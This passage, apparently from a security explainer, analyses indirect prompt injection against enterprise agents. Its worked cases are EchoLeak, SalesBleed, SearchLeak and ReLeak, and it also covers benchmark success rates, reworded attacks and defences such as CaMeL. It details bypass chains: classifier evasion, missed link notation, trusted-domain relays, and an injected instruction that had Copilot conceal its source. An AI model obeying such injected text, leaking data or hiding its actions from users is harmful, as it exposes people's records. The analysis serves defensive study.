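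The 88% is a poor guide to what would happen at the insurer. Lan and colleagues deliberately made things easy for the attacker: the secret was already in the context, and the vendor's standing instructions contained little more than the format for tool calls. They also tested only one small model, far weaker than those in current products. They suspect that stronger models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions better. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest otherwise, at least when a developer trains a model against such attacks. The 95% figure also depends on the set-up, but the reason for it applies to any agent that can call a tool and then answer normally.

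Lan and colleagues attribute the flaw to the way developers assemble the prompt rather than to misalignment in the model. Their experiment can't settle this because they didn't vary the model. If a better-trained model had ignored the instruction in the same prompt, the original model's training would seem to be part of the cause.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that Microsoft rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, shows how many safeguards can fail in one attack. The attacker had no account at the target company and couldn't query Copilot, but could email an employee from any address and expect that employee to use Copilot occasionally. Copilot could search the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history.

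The first safeguard was a classifier, a program that inspects incoming text and tries to block prompt injections before they reach the model. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the email's instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. Attackers can disguise an injection using almost any topic, tone or language, so a classifier would need a great many examples.

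Copilot then had to retrieve the email. It splits long documents into chunks and retrieves those that resemble the user's question, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. Aim Labs therefore wrote one long email with sections on many ordinary office topics, such as leave and induction for new staff, and repeated the instructions in each section. A question about any of these topics could bring that section into the prompt.

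Once there, the text instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context, a step Ravia calls a scope violation. The context could include the whole conversation so far and whatever Copilot had fetched for the current question. But the attacker couldn't choose the subject, so if a claims handler had asked about Keller, the attacker would have got something about Keller.

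Microsoft had also anticipated that an attacker might use links. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but its filter caught only those written in the usual form in Markdown, the notation that chat programs use for formatting. Markdown has a second, less common form for links, which the filter missed. It also missed images written in the second form, so the attack no longer depended on the user clicking a link.

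The next obstacle was Copilot's content security policy, which lists the domains the user's browser may load material from. The policy blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed many of Microsoft's own domains, so Aim Labs looked for a service on those domains that would pass a request on to the attacker. They found one in SharePoint, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They also found a preview service in Microsoft Teams that fetched any address it received, without that step. This made the attack zero-click, meaning that it needed no action from the victim beyond ordinary use of Copilot.

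Copilot normally cites the sources for its answers, and a citation of a stranger's email might have made the user suspicious. The attacker wrote in the email that the recipient should not mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed that instruction. According to Reddy and Gujral, the user would have seen at most a broken link or image.

Most of these failures were in conventional software. The link filter missed a valid notation, and the browser policy allowed a service that would contact any server. Web developers have known about both kinds of mistake for years. Copilot's model also followed the instructions in the email, and the classifier missed the attack. Either a model that ignored the email or a complete link filter would have stopped the theft, so there is no obvious reason to call only one of these failures the cause.

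Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May. On June 11, Microsoft published an advisory and Aim Labs published its findings. As far as Aim Labs knew, no setting available to an administrator would have prevented the attack. Customers were exposed for about four months after Microsoft learned of the flaw. They didn't know about it during that time, and could have done little to protect themselves except stop using Copilot.

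Reddy and Gujral describe some of the changes Microsoft made. Copilot now strips the overlooked link notation and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These changes limit what reaches the model and what leaves it, but they don't make the model less likely to follow instructions in an email. The insurer could hardly exclude external messages when handling claims, because its assistant needs to read Keller's.

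Nobody has reported a theft through EchoLeak. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been affected, and Reddy and Gujral, also citing Microsoft, write that there was no evidence of exploitation. The reliability of Microsoft's statements depends on how well it could search for the attack. It was probably in a good position to do so, because the stolen data would have travelled through its own Teams service. Customers were in a much worse position, because they would have had to notice an image request to a Microsoft domain among thousands of legitimate ones.

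Ravia's claim that EchoLeak is the first zero-click AI vulnerability needs some qualification. Zenity points out that its technology chief, Michael Bargury, showed at the 2024 Black Hat conference how to make Copilot give up sensitive data during everyday use. Willison considers EchoLeak an extended variant of earlier attacks. Ravia responds that the earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot to a malicious document or tightly limited what the attacker could take. EchoLeak required only an email, and it defeated several recommended safeguards in a product that many companies had already connected to their data.

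### SalesBleed

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. Its Agentforce platform lets them build agents that work on those records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes a group of flaws in Agentforce that the security company Zenity reported to Salesforce in June 2026 and published on September 24 under the name SalesBleed.

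The attack began with a form on a company's public website. Salesforce customers use such forms to collect enquiries from potential buyers, and each submission becomes a record in the CRM system. An attacker could hide instructions in a submission, and nobody at the company had to click on anything for them to take effect. When an agent later processed the record as part of its normal work, it followed the instructions, searched the CRM system and sent out data such as company names and deal sizes.

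In SalesBleed, the data left through domain-name (DNS) lookups, which got past Trusted URLs, the Salesforce control meant to remove unapproved web addresses from an agent's output. Lan and colleagues had left DNS out of their experiment, so SalesBleed adds evidence that this route works in a commercial product.

SalesBleed also let an attacker reach data the user had not asked about. In EchoLeak, as Ravia describes it, the email took whatever the user's question had already brought into Copilot's context. The form submission in SalesBleed instead contained an instruction for the agent to run its own query. Zenity's researchers noted that they could have requested anything the agent's query tool could access, which typically includes accounts and contacts. In a comparable attack on the insurer, the loss would depend on the permissions of the assistant's account rather than on what a handler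 had asked.

The case also shows that "internal" data can include text from outside the company. The insurer probably has a website form for quote requests, which would create CRM records from what people type. An employee might reasonably assume that a colleague wrote those records, because they sit in the company's own database, behind its access controls. If the assistant reads them, blocking email from unknown senders won't keep strangers' text out of the prompt.

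Salesforce remedied SalesBleed on August 18 by fixing the gap in Trusted URLs. It had fixed a similar injection flaw in Agentforce a year before. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* reports that Noma Security notified Salesforce of that flaw on July 28, 2025, and that by September 8 Salesforce had stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an April entry in its AI incident monitor, covers earlier flaws that let attackers use public forms to extract data from Agentforce and from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Both vendors patched them.

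The 2025 and 2026 repairs each blocked the route that researchers had reported for sending data out. The agent still read text from strangers and had access to the same records, so anyone who found another route could take data out again.

### SearchLeak and ReLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on June 15, 2026, describes a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot's search function for companies. The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious websites were unlikely to stop it.

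A link to a search page can contain the search terms, so that the page opens with the results already loaded. Copilot treated the terms in the link as instructions and carried them out. The attacker could tell it to find an email and put the subject line into the address of an image. Many services put security codes in subject lines, so the subject line alone can be valuable. The attacker could also reach calendar entries and company files if the victim had access to them.

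To guard against dangerous output, Microsoft wrapped Copilot's answer in a format that makes the browser show code as plain text. But Microsoft applied this format only once the answer was complete, and the browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it. The browser had therefore already requested the image before the safeguard took effect. The request went to Bing, which Copilot's browser policy allowed, and Bing's image search passed it on to the attacker's server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

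In EchoLeak, the malicious text arrived in an email, which a well-trained model should treat as information, not as instructions. The fault in SearchLeak lay in the software, which accepted the contents of an attacker's link as the user's own request. A model that obeyed its user and ignored every command in retrieved text would still have carried out the attacker's instructions, so better training against injected emails would not have helped.

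In December 2026, the researchers who found EchoLeak reported three new zero-click attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Their group, Aim Labs, had by then become part of the network security company Cato Networks. Each attack began with an email that could sit unread in the inbox until the user asked Copilot for something and Copilot retrieved it. Microsoft completed its fixes on September 17, November 11 and November 15, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and the researchers knew of no real-world use of the attacks.

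The ReLeak attacks sent data out in three ways. The first put the data into the address of an image, and Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that Bing again relayed the request. The second used a link to a saved file. The third had Copilot run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was documented as blocking outgoing traffic. AIAIAI.FYI notes that the block failed. This is a problem for the insurer's security team, which has little evidence besides the vendor's documentation for judging whether an agent can send data out.

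In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They have a commercial interest in saying so, because their employer sells protection for AI agents. The same is true of Zenity. A run of discoveries also doesn't prove that products are getting worse, since more people are now looking for flaws of this kind. Still, Microsoft and Salesforce thought the flaws real enough to fix, and the similarities between the flaws are hard to dismiss. In both 2025 and 2026, image requests carried data out of Copilot through a trusted Microsoft service.

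Relays also make a theft hard to detect afterwards. Lan and colleagues could count every leak because they ran the attacker's server, but the insurer would have only its own records. If an attacker took Keller's diagnosis through Bing, the insurer's network log would show a claims handler's browser contacting Bing. Bing's request to the attacker would appear only in Microsoft's records. To find the leak, someone at the insurer would have to read the full address of the browser's request to Bing and recognise the diagnosis in it.

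## How often attacks are tried and succeed

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. If testers send an agent 200 malicious emails and four of them make it leak data, the rate is 2%. Published rates for recent models range from 0% to 91%, and the same model can get 0% in one test and 10% in another. The rate depends on what testers count as an attempt, how many attempts they allow, how hard the attacker works, how closely the task resembles real work, and whether the product's safeguards are on. These tests don't measure how often criminals attack companies through their agents, and there is much less evidence about that.

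### What testers count

Gray Swan, which sells security testing and protection for AI systems, held a three-week public competition in which participants tried to hijack agents for a share of $40,000. The UK's AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored it. Participants wrote malicious text for an email, web page or file that the agent would read. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and participants had to write text in a marketing email that made the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

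Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to request a ruling, so they could skip attempts that seemed to have failed. The successes were 12.8% of the 67,634 rulings they requested.

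In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also kept the harmful action out of its answer to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the conditions for its answer in only about half of those, which gives its published success rate of 8.5%. Under this rule, an attack that made the insurer's assistant send Ms Keller's file to a stranger would count as failed if the assistant then told the claims handler.

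### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the rate falls to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same chance.

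Real attempts don't follow the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an Anthropic model on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks:

| Attempts allowed | Observed success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

A likely reason for the gap is that some targets are harder than others. Suppose an attacker's methods never work on half of an agent's tasks and work 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task is 43%, instead of the 63% it would be if every task had a 1% success rate, because repeated attempts on the immune half always fail. Resending the same email also adds little to the attacker's chances if the model responds to it in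 nearly the same way each time.

In the competition, successes against two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply when participants discovered wordings that worked widely. One template told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Gray Swan observed that the number of successes kept rising as attempts accumulated, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

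An attack that has worked once is far more reliable than a new one. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks, and for the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate in the competition, 0.5%, but that rate mostly reflects people still looking for an attack. Someone who has found one can expect it to work about half the time or more on the same task.

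A stranger who practises on his own copy of the insurer's assistant might therefore need only a few emails. The vendor's other customers probably use the same model, so the same emails may work on them too. Attacks also transferred between models, though mostly in one direction. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded on Opus.

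### Attackers who adapt

Early benchmarks used a fixed set of attacks. The best known, AgentDojo (2024), has 97 tasks for agents that use tools, and testers hide injections in the tools' output. Fixed attacks make it easy to compare models, but they go out of date, and developers can train against them. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the models failed too rarely for the tests to show which was better. A high score on AgentDojo now gives a buyer little information.

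*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that beat most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network and security company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns, and the two tests ranked the models differently. A company that chooses a model by its single-prompt score may therefore not get the one that best resists an attack over several turns.

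Participants in Gray Swan's competition could adapt their attacks. Unusually, they also saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. This seems too strong, because the rates average over participants of very different skill, a few of whom disproportionately influenced the results, and a specialist could well do better than the average. The most successful tactic was forged reasoning, which Ye and colleagues had also found effective.

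Gray Swan's earlier competition, in 2025, drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and 27.1% of the indirect injections succeeded. The drop to 3.2% in the later competition is encouraging, but it reflects different scenarios and a different definition of success as well as better models.

### More realistic work

Many tests use short, artificial tasks, but PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* starts from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. *FrontierBreach* adds malicious content modelled on attacks that PromptArmor's researchers have found. The attacker's goals include stealing data and deploying ransomware. PromptArmor sells security assessments of the AI products that companies buy.

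Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models. Grok 4.5 was the most vulnerable, at 91.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor added later, had the lowest rate at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. PromptArmor knows of no other benchmark in which an attack on Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded.

The published percentages are all consistent with 210 runs per model, probably 42 test cases run five times each. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would then be five successful runs. If all five were repeats of one test case, they would show that one attack works but give little evidence of how often attacks succeed. PromptArmor's own margin of error for this model, 2.2 percentage points either way, already gives a range from almost zero to nearly 5%.

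PromptArmor also advertises its benchmark's high success rates as a merit, and a security company benefits from alarming numbers. The successes can still be real, but a test designed to achieve high rates will favour attacks that work. The benchmark is better evidence of what a capable attacker could do than of what an average malicious email would do.

### What model developers report

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI's October card lists GPT-6 Sol's resistance as 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection. About one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks therefore succeeded, so almost all the remaining weakness is to indirect injection, which matters more to the insurer.

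For an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported a 3.77% success rate for indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such figures are not the probability of a breach in a working product. FrontierBreach supports that caution, since its attacks on the same model succeeded 33.3% of the time. Both figures could be correct, because PromptArmor used different attacks and longer tasks, and ran every model at a medium reasoning setting.

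Anthropic publishes more detail, including success rates for repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards around the model reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A buyer would need to know which figure applies to the product it is buying, because another vendor's agent may use the same model without the same safeguards.

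Anthropic's newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, though that result is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2% of similar scenarios. On Gray Swan's general test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In FrontierBreach, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 10.0% of the time.

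Comparing one system card with the next can also mislead. Digital Applied (2026) analyzes Anthropic's June card and gives success rates for adaptive attacks on coding agents of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. In February, the rate for Opus 4.6 was 0%. Either Opus 4.8 was weaker in this respect than Opus 4.6 or the attacks had become stronger, and the percentages alone don't show which.

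Google has disclosed less than OpenAI or Anthropic. When VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents in spring 2026, it found no published injection results for the Gemini 3 models. OpenAI had published a single score, from a test with known attacks, while Anthropic had published results for four kinds of use and several numbers of attempts. Fuller disclosure can make a developer look worse. Anthropic's 78.6% figure comes from a test of 200 attempts, and a developer that reports results for only one attempt publishes no comparable figure. OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models with new system cards in November 2026, so the system-card figures here describe slightly older models.

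### Risk scores and ordinary leaks

Some assessments rate an agent's exposure without attacking it. In the second quarter of 2026, the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) scored 100 agents that were on sale or publicly available on how easily an attacker can reach them, how much damage they could do if hijacked, and how strong their defences are. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) calls the review independent. The company sells AI security, though contributors from standards bodies and other organisations took part.

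The review found the three conditions for data theft in 98% of the agents. Only 11% were "Fortified Leaders", which Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* defines as agents that are widely exposed and strongly defended. Well-defended agents with little exposure belong to another category, so 11% isn't the share with strong defences. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) misreported this figure in its headline as the share of agents that "survive a single hostile document".

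AIRQ is more useful for judging consequences. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer came out worst because they combine broad access with weak defences. The same reasoning applies to the insurer's assistant, although it is neither type of agent. A hijacked assistant could leak one file if it had access to one claim at a time, or thousands if it had a handler's full permissions, but the attack success rate would be the same in both cases.

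Attack success rates also leave out accidental leaks, so an insurer that bought the model with the lowest rate would still have this problem. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested three agents on ordinary tasks with simulated users (Singapore AISI, 2026). None completed every scenario both correctly and safely. The agents often finished the task but opened information they didn't need or disclosed it to the wrong person. The claims assistant could do this if it answered a clinic's question about an invoice and added details of Keller's other treatment.

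### Attempts, demonstrations and losses

Reports of attacks "in the wild" often show only that someone planted an instruction, not that an agent followed it or that data reached the attacker.

In April 2026, researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint reported on instructions for AI agents hidden in web content. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, took their findings as proof that attackers were already turning companies' own agents against them, and listed stolen data and credentials among the results. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells data security. The case he describes in most detail is GrafanaGhost, a flaw that researchers discovered and demonstrated in an assistant for monitoring software.

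A hidden command on a web page is evidence that someone attempted an attack. Whether the attack succeeded depends on which agents read the page, what data they had and what they sent. A count of such pages is also a poor measure of the insurer's risk, because it leaves out private mailboxes, where a stranger's email to the claims department would arrive.

Demonstrations prove that a particular product was vulnerable, but they don't show how many criminals tried anything similar. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, PromptArmor showed how a file with hidden instructions could make the agent send out confidential documents. VentureBeat presented this under a heading about real-world attacks, though the attackers were researchers. EchoLeak and SalesBleed are also demonstrations.

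Criminal interest appears to be growing. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents with indirect prompt injection. Such tools could let people carry out skilled attacks they couldn't devise themselves, which would matter more than a small change in how often attacks on a model succeed. Other alarming figures concern attackers using AI agents as tools. Tech Times, for example, mentions an agent that compromised more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries, without the attacker having to hijack an agent belonging to the victim.

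Confirmed losses are much harder to find. Nobody has reported any from EchoLeak or the ReLeak attacks on Copilot. Cross reports that IBM, which sells security services, puts the average cost of a breach from prompt injection at $5.89 million. If IBM calculated this from actual breaches, some companies have already suffered losses. But the average doesn't show how many companies were breached, which ones, or what the attackers took.

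The shortage of named victims is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. An agent's answer can look harmless and a relay can hide where the data went, so a company might not notice a theft, or might find the stolen data without learning that an agent had sent it. Published flaws and planted commands don't show how often thefts happen either, so any precise annual probability of theft by injection is a guess.

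### From a test rate to one company's risk

The insurer could estimate how many leaks to expect each year by multiplying four quantities: the number of malicious emails it receives in a year, the share of them that the assistant retrieves, the share of those that the model obeys, and the share of those that get data past the remaining controls. A model's attack success rate usually covers only the third quantity, though some tests of whole products also include the fourth.

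Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insurer receives 200 malicious emails a year and the assistant retrieves 50 of them. If the model obeys 2% of those and the other controls stop half of the resulting attempts to send data out, the insurer can expect one leak every two years. If the sender has practised on his own copy and found an email that the model obeys half the time, the same 50 retrievals produce 12 or 13 leaks a year, with no change in the model. The insurer might notice the first few leaks and block the sender, but he would already have the data.

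These estimates count leaks without accounting for their size, which varies widely. A small chance of leaking every file the handler is allowed to open could easily matter more to the insurer than a much larger chance of leaking one invoice.

Published rates are still useful for choosing between models if they come from the same test. The difference between 2.4% and 91.4% in FrontierBreach is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon may be. A successful attack in any realistic test also shows that the model can fail in that way, even if the overall rate is low.

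The insurer would learn more about its own risk by testing a copy of its assistant with invented customer records but the same permissions, tools and safeguards. The testers should have time to adapt, and they should count every data leak, including any the assistant conceals. The result would apply only to those testers and that version of the product, so the insurer has to test again if the developer updates the model or someone at the insurer connects another database.

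## Defences and what each can guarantee

Some defences make a successful attack less likely, while others make a particular outcome impossible whatever the model does. If a developer trains the insurer's model to ignore commands in emails, commands in a stranger's email will succeed less often. If the insurer removes the assistant's web tool, no email can make the model use it. Engineers say that the second kind of defence works by construction.

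Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", since an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. He is right that no attack success rate, however low, amounts to a guarantee. But he is too harsh on partial defences, which still stop careless attackers and reduce the number of leaks a company can expect.

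Training, marking untrusted text, detection filters and confidentiality instructions all lower the probability of a leak. Least privilege, outbound blocking and separating the part of the agent that reads from the part that acts can rule out certain outcomes. Human approval partly belongs to both groups, because software can make the agent pause but a person decides what happens next.

### Training, marking, filters and instructions

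In spotlighting, a vendor puts special markers around each email and tells the model that nothing between them is a command. In prompt sandwiching, the software repeats the handler's question after the email so that the question is the last thing the model reads. Filters, such as the classifier that EchoLeak got past, inspect text entering or leaving the agent.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tests 12 defences that span all these types. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, usually against a fixed set of attacks. The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 participants. Success rates against spotlighting and sandwiching rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. The rate against a model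 trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks succeeded against three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and against the fourth 71% of the time.

These figures are for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. The automated search also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger emailing the insurer would not. The researchers still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. They also note that in image recognition, training produced real robustness when developers generated new attacks during training instead of reusing old ones. OpenAI generates injections with GPT-Red, which is closer to that method than training on a fixed collection is. This may be one reason its newer models resist injections better.

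A more basic limit of marking is that markers, like role tags, work only if the model follows them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show that marking guarantees nothing if the attacker can choose how the model interprets text.

### Reworded attacks

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studied how much an attack's success depends on its wording. The test agent held an invented secret token and had instructions to send it only to one trusted server. Its task was to summarise a web page containing text meant to make it send the token elsewhere. An attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the token after reading the malicious page but not after reading a clean version.

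The researchers began with ten types of plainly worded attack, such as direct commands, hidden text and fake policy notices. Among the three models they tested first, the attacks succeeded less often on the more capable ones, with rates of 19.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 10.0% for GPT-4o mini and 0% for GPT-4o. They then reworded one type of attack so that it no longer looked like a request for a secret. One page presented the token as a signature that the summary had to include, and another presented it as a configuration value. Both worked on GPT-4o in all 20 attempts.

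| Model | Plainly worded attacks | Reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Small changes in wording greatly raised or lowered the success rate. Five paraphrases of the signature page succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of them at random would have had about a 96% chance that at least one worked. Paraphrases of the configuration page averaged 14%, and 13 pretexts written from scratch failed in all 130 attempts. Calling the token a credential seemed to make the model less likely to comply. An attacker therefore gains most from a page that already works, which they can reword or pass on.

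The confidentiality instruction did very little to prevent attacks. When Rahman and Kim deleted it, plainly worded attacks on GPT-4o still failed, and the success rate of reworded ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the variation between runs. The model apparently didn't apply an instruction to keep the token confidential to a request to add a signature to a summary. The researchers then told it not to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the token "in any form", and all 120 attempts failed. When they removed "in any form" and kept only a list of specific actions, 39 of 80 attempts succeeded.

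An insurer loses nothing by writing its agent's instructions broadly, but it can't rely on them. Rahman and Kim couldn't test whether the broad instruction would stop an unfamiliar attack, because they found no new pretext that worked even against the weaker one.

A separate detector did much better than the agent. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged the malicious pages in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean pages, although the same model often obeyed the malicious ones when asked to summarise them. This is consistent with the poor results for filters in *The Attacker Moves Second*, because Rahman and Kim had described the attack to the detector in advance and had not written the pages to fool it.

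The percentages are a poor guide to current products because GPT-4o is more than two years old, the other models are small, and the agent could take only one step. When the researchers tried some of the reworded pages on the ChatGPT product, none of 48 valid attempts succeeded, but they couldn't tell which safeguard was responsible. The study is better evidence that a system with a 0% score on familiar attacks can still have a serious weakness. For example, a stranger who asks the claims assistant for Ms Keller's diagnosis might have less success than one who describes her diagnosis code as a reference number that the currency website requires.

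### Least privilege and outbound blocking

Least privilege limits how much data an attack can expose. If the assistant can open only Keller's file while the handler works on her claim, a malicious email can't make it open the other 39,999, even if the model follows its instructions completely, though Keller's own file remains exposed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials for a single task, checked by the system that holds the data. The database or mail server has to do this check, because telling the model to open only one file would again rely on its judgement.

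Outbound blocking can protect Keller's file too. One method is an allow-list of the only destinations the agent may contact. It restricts where requests go, regardless of what they contain, so an attacker can't defeat it by disguising the data. Rahman and Kim also built a guard that searched outgoing requests for the token. It stopped the token in plain text but missed it in all 20 attempts when the token was spelled backwards. They improved the guard to decode several disguises, but it still missed the token every time they used ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on. Data loss prevention software that searches for Keller's diagnosis has the same weakness.

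An allow-list does not prevent leaks through the destinations it approves. EchoLeak got data out through an approved Microsoft service that relayed requests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if email is the approved channel, an injected command can send sensitive data in a plausible message. Dongol describes a subtler leak through an approved address that relays nothing. An email could tell the agent to open that address only if Keller has a particular illness. The request would contain no confidential data, but anyone who could see whether the agent made it would learn whether Keller has the illness.

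OpenAI sells outbound blocking as a product feature called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, browsing in this mode uses only saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This closes one route for data theft, but others may remain. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that the mode "does not guarantee that data exfiltration cannot happen", because connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features may still let data out.

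The insurer could easily close its most obvious route. Its assistant opens web pages mainly to find exchange rates, which ordinary software could download every morning. The assistant would then need no web tool, though the insurer would also have to stop the chat window from loading outside images.

### Separating reading from acting

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build agents on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Some of the six are much stricter than others.

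In the strictest design, the model only chooses from a list of fixed actions and never sees the results. A more flexible agent plans its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted and then keeps to the plan. An injected command can't add a call, but it can change what a planned call contains, such as the text of an email the agent was already going to send. The agent can also give each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a number or a yes/no answer. A malicious invoice could then make that model return a wrong number but couldn't pass a command to the agent.

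Software can also take tools away partway through a task. Dongol proves that if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use, injected commands can't leak anything that the planned task wouldn't have leaked anyway. The proof covers agents that fix their plan in advance and assumes, among other things, that each injected command makes a single tool call and that the model can't reach a tool any other way. If the agent reads a stranger's email and loses its web tool only afterwards, the model can use that tool in between to send out whatever the agent already holds. The proof also doesn't establish that the agent remains useful, since an agent that isn't allowed to do anything would satisfy it.

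### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines separation with checks on where data comes from. It extends a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model plans and calls tools while a quarantined model reads untrusted text. In that design, if the quarantined model had to find an email address in a document, an injected command could make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model would send the data there without having read the command.

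Suppose the claims assistant ran on CaMeL when the handler asked how much of Keller's Zurich invoice her policy covered in euros:

1. **Planning.** The privileged model sees the handler's question and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up Keller's cover, fetches the rate for Swiss francs and calculates the answer.
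2. **Running the program.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program. The privileged model doesn't see what the tools return.
3. **Reading.** The interpreter gives the invoice to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The program accepts only a number in reply.
4. **Tagging.** The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything it calculates from the invoice keeps the invoice's tags.
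5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the insurer's policies. The address of the currency page depends only on the handler's question, so the call goes ahead. If the address contained anything from Keller's file, the interpreter would block the call or ask the handler.

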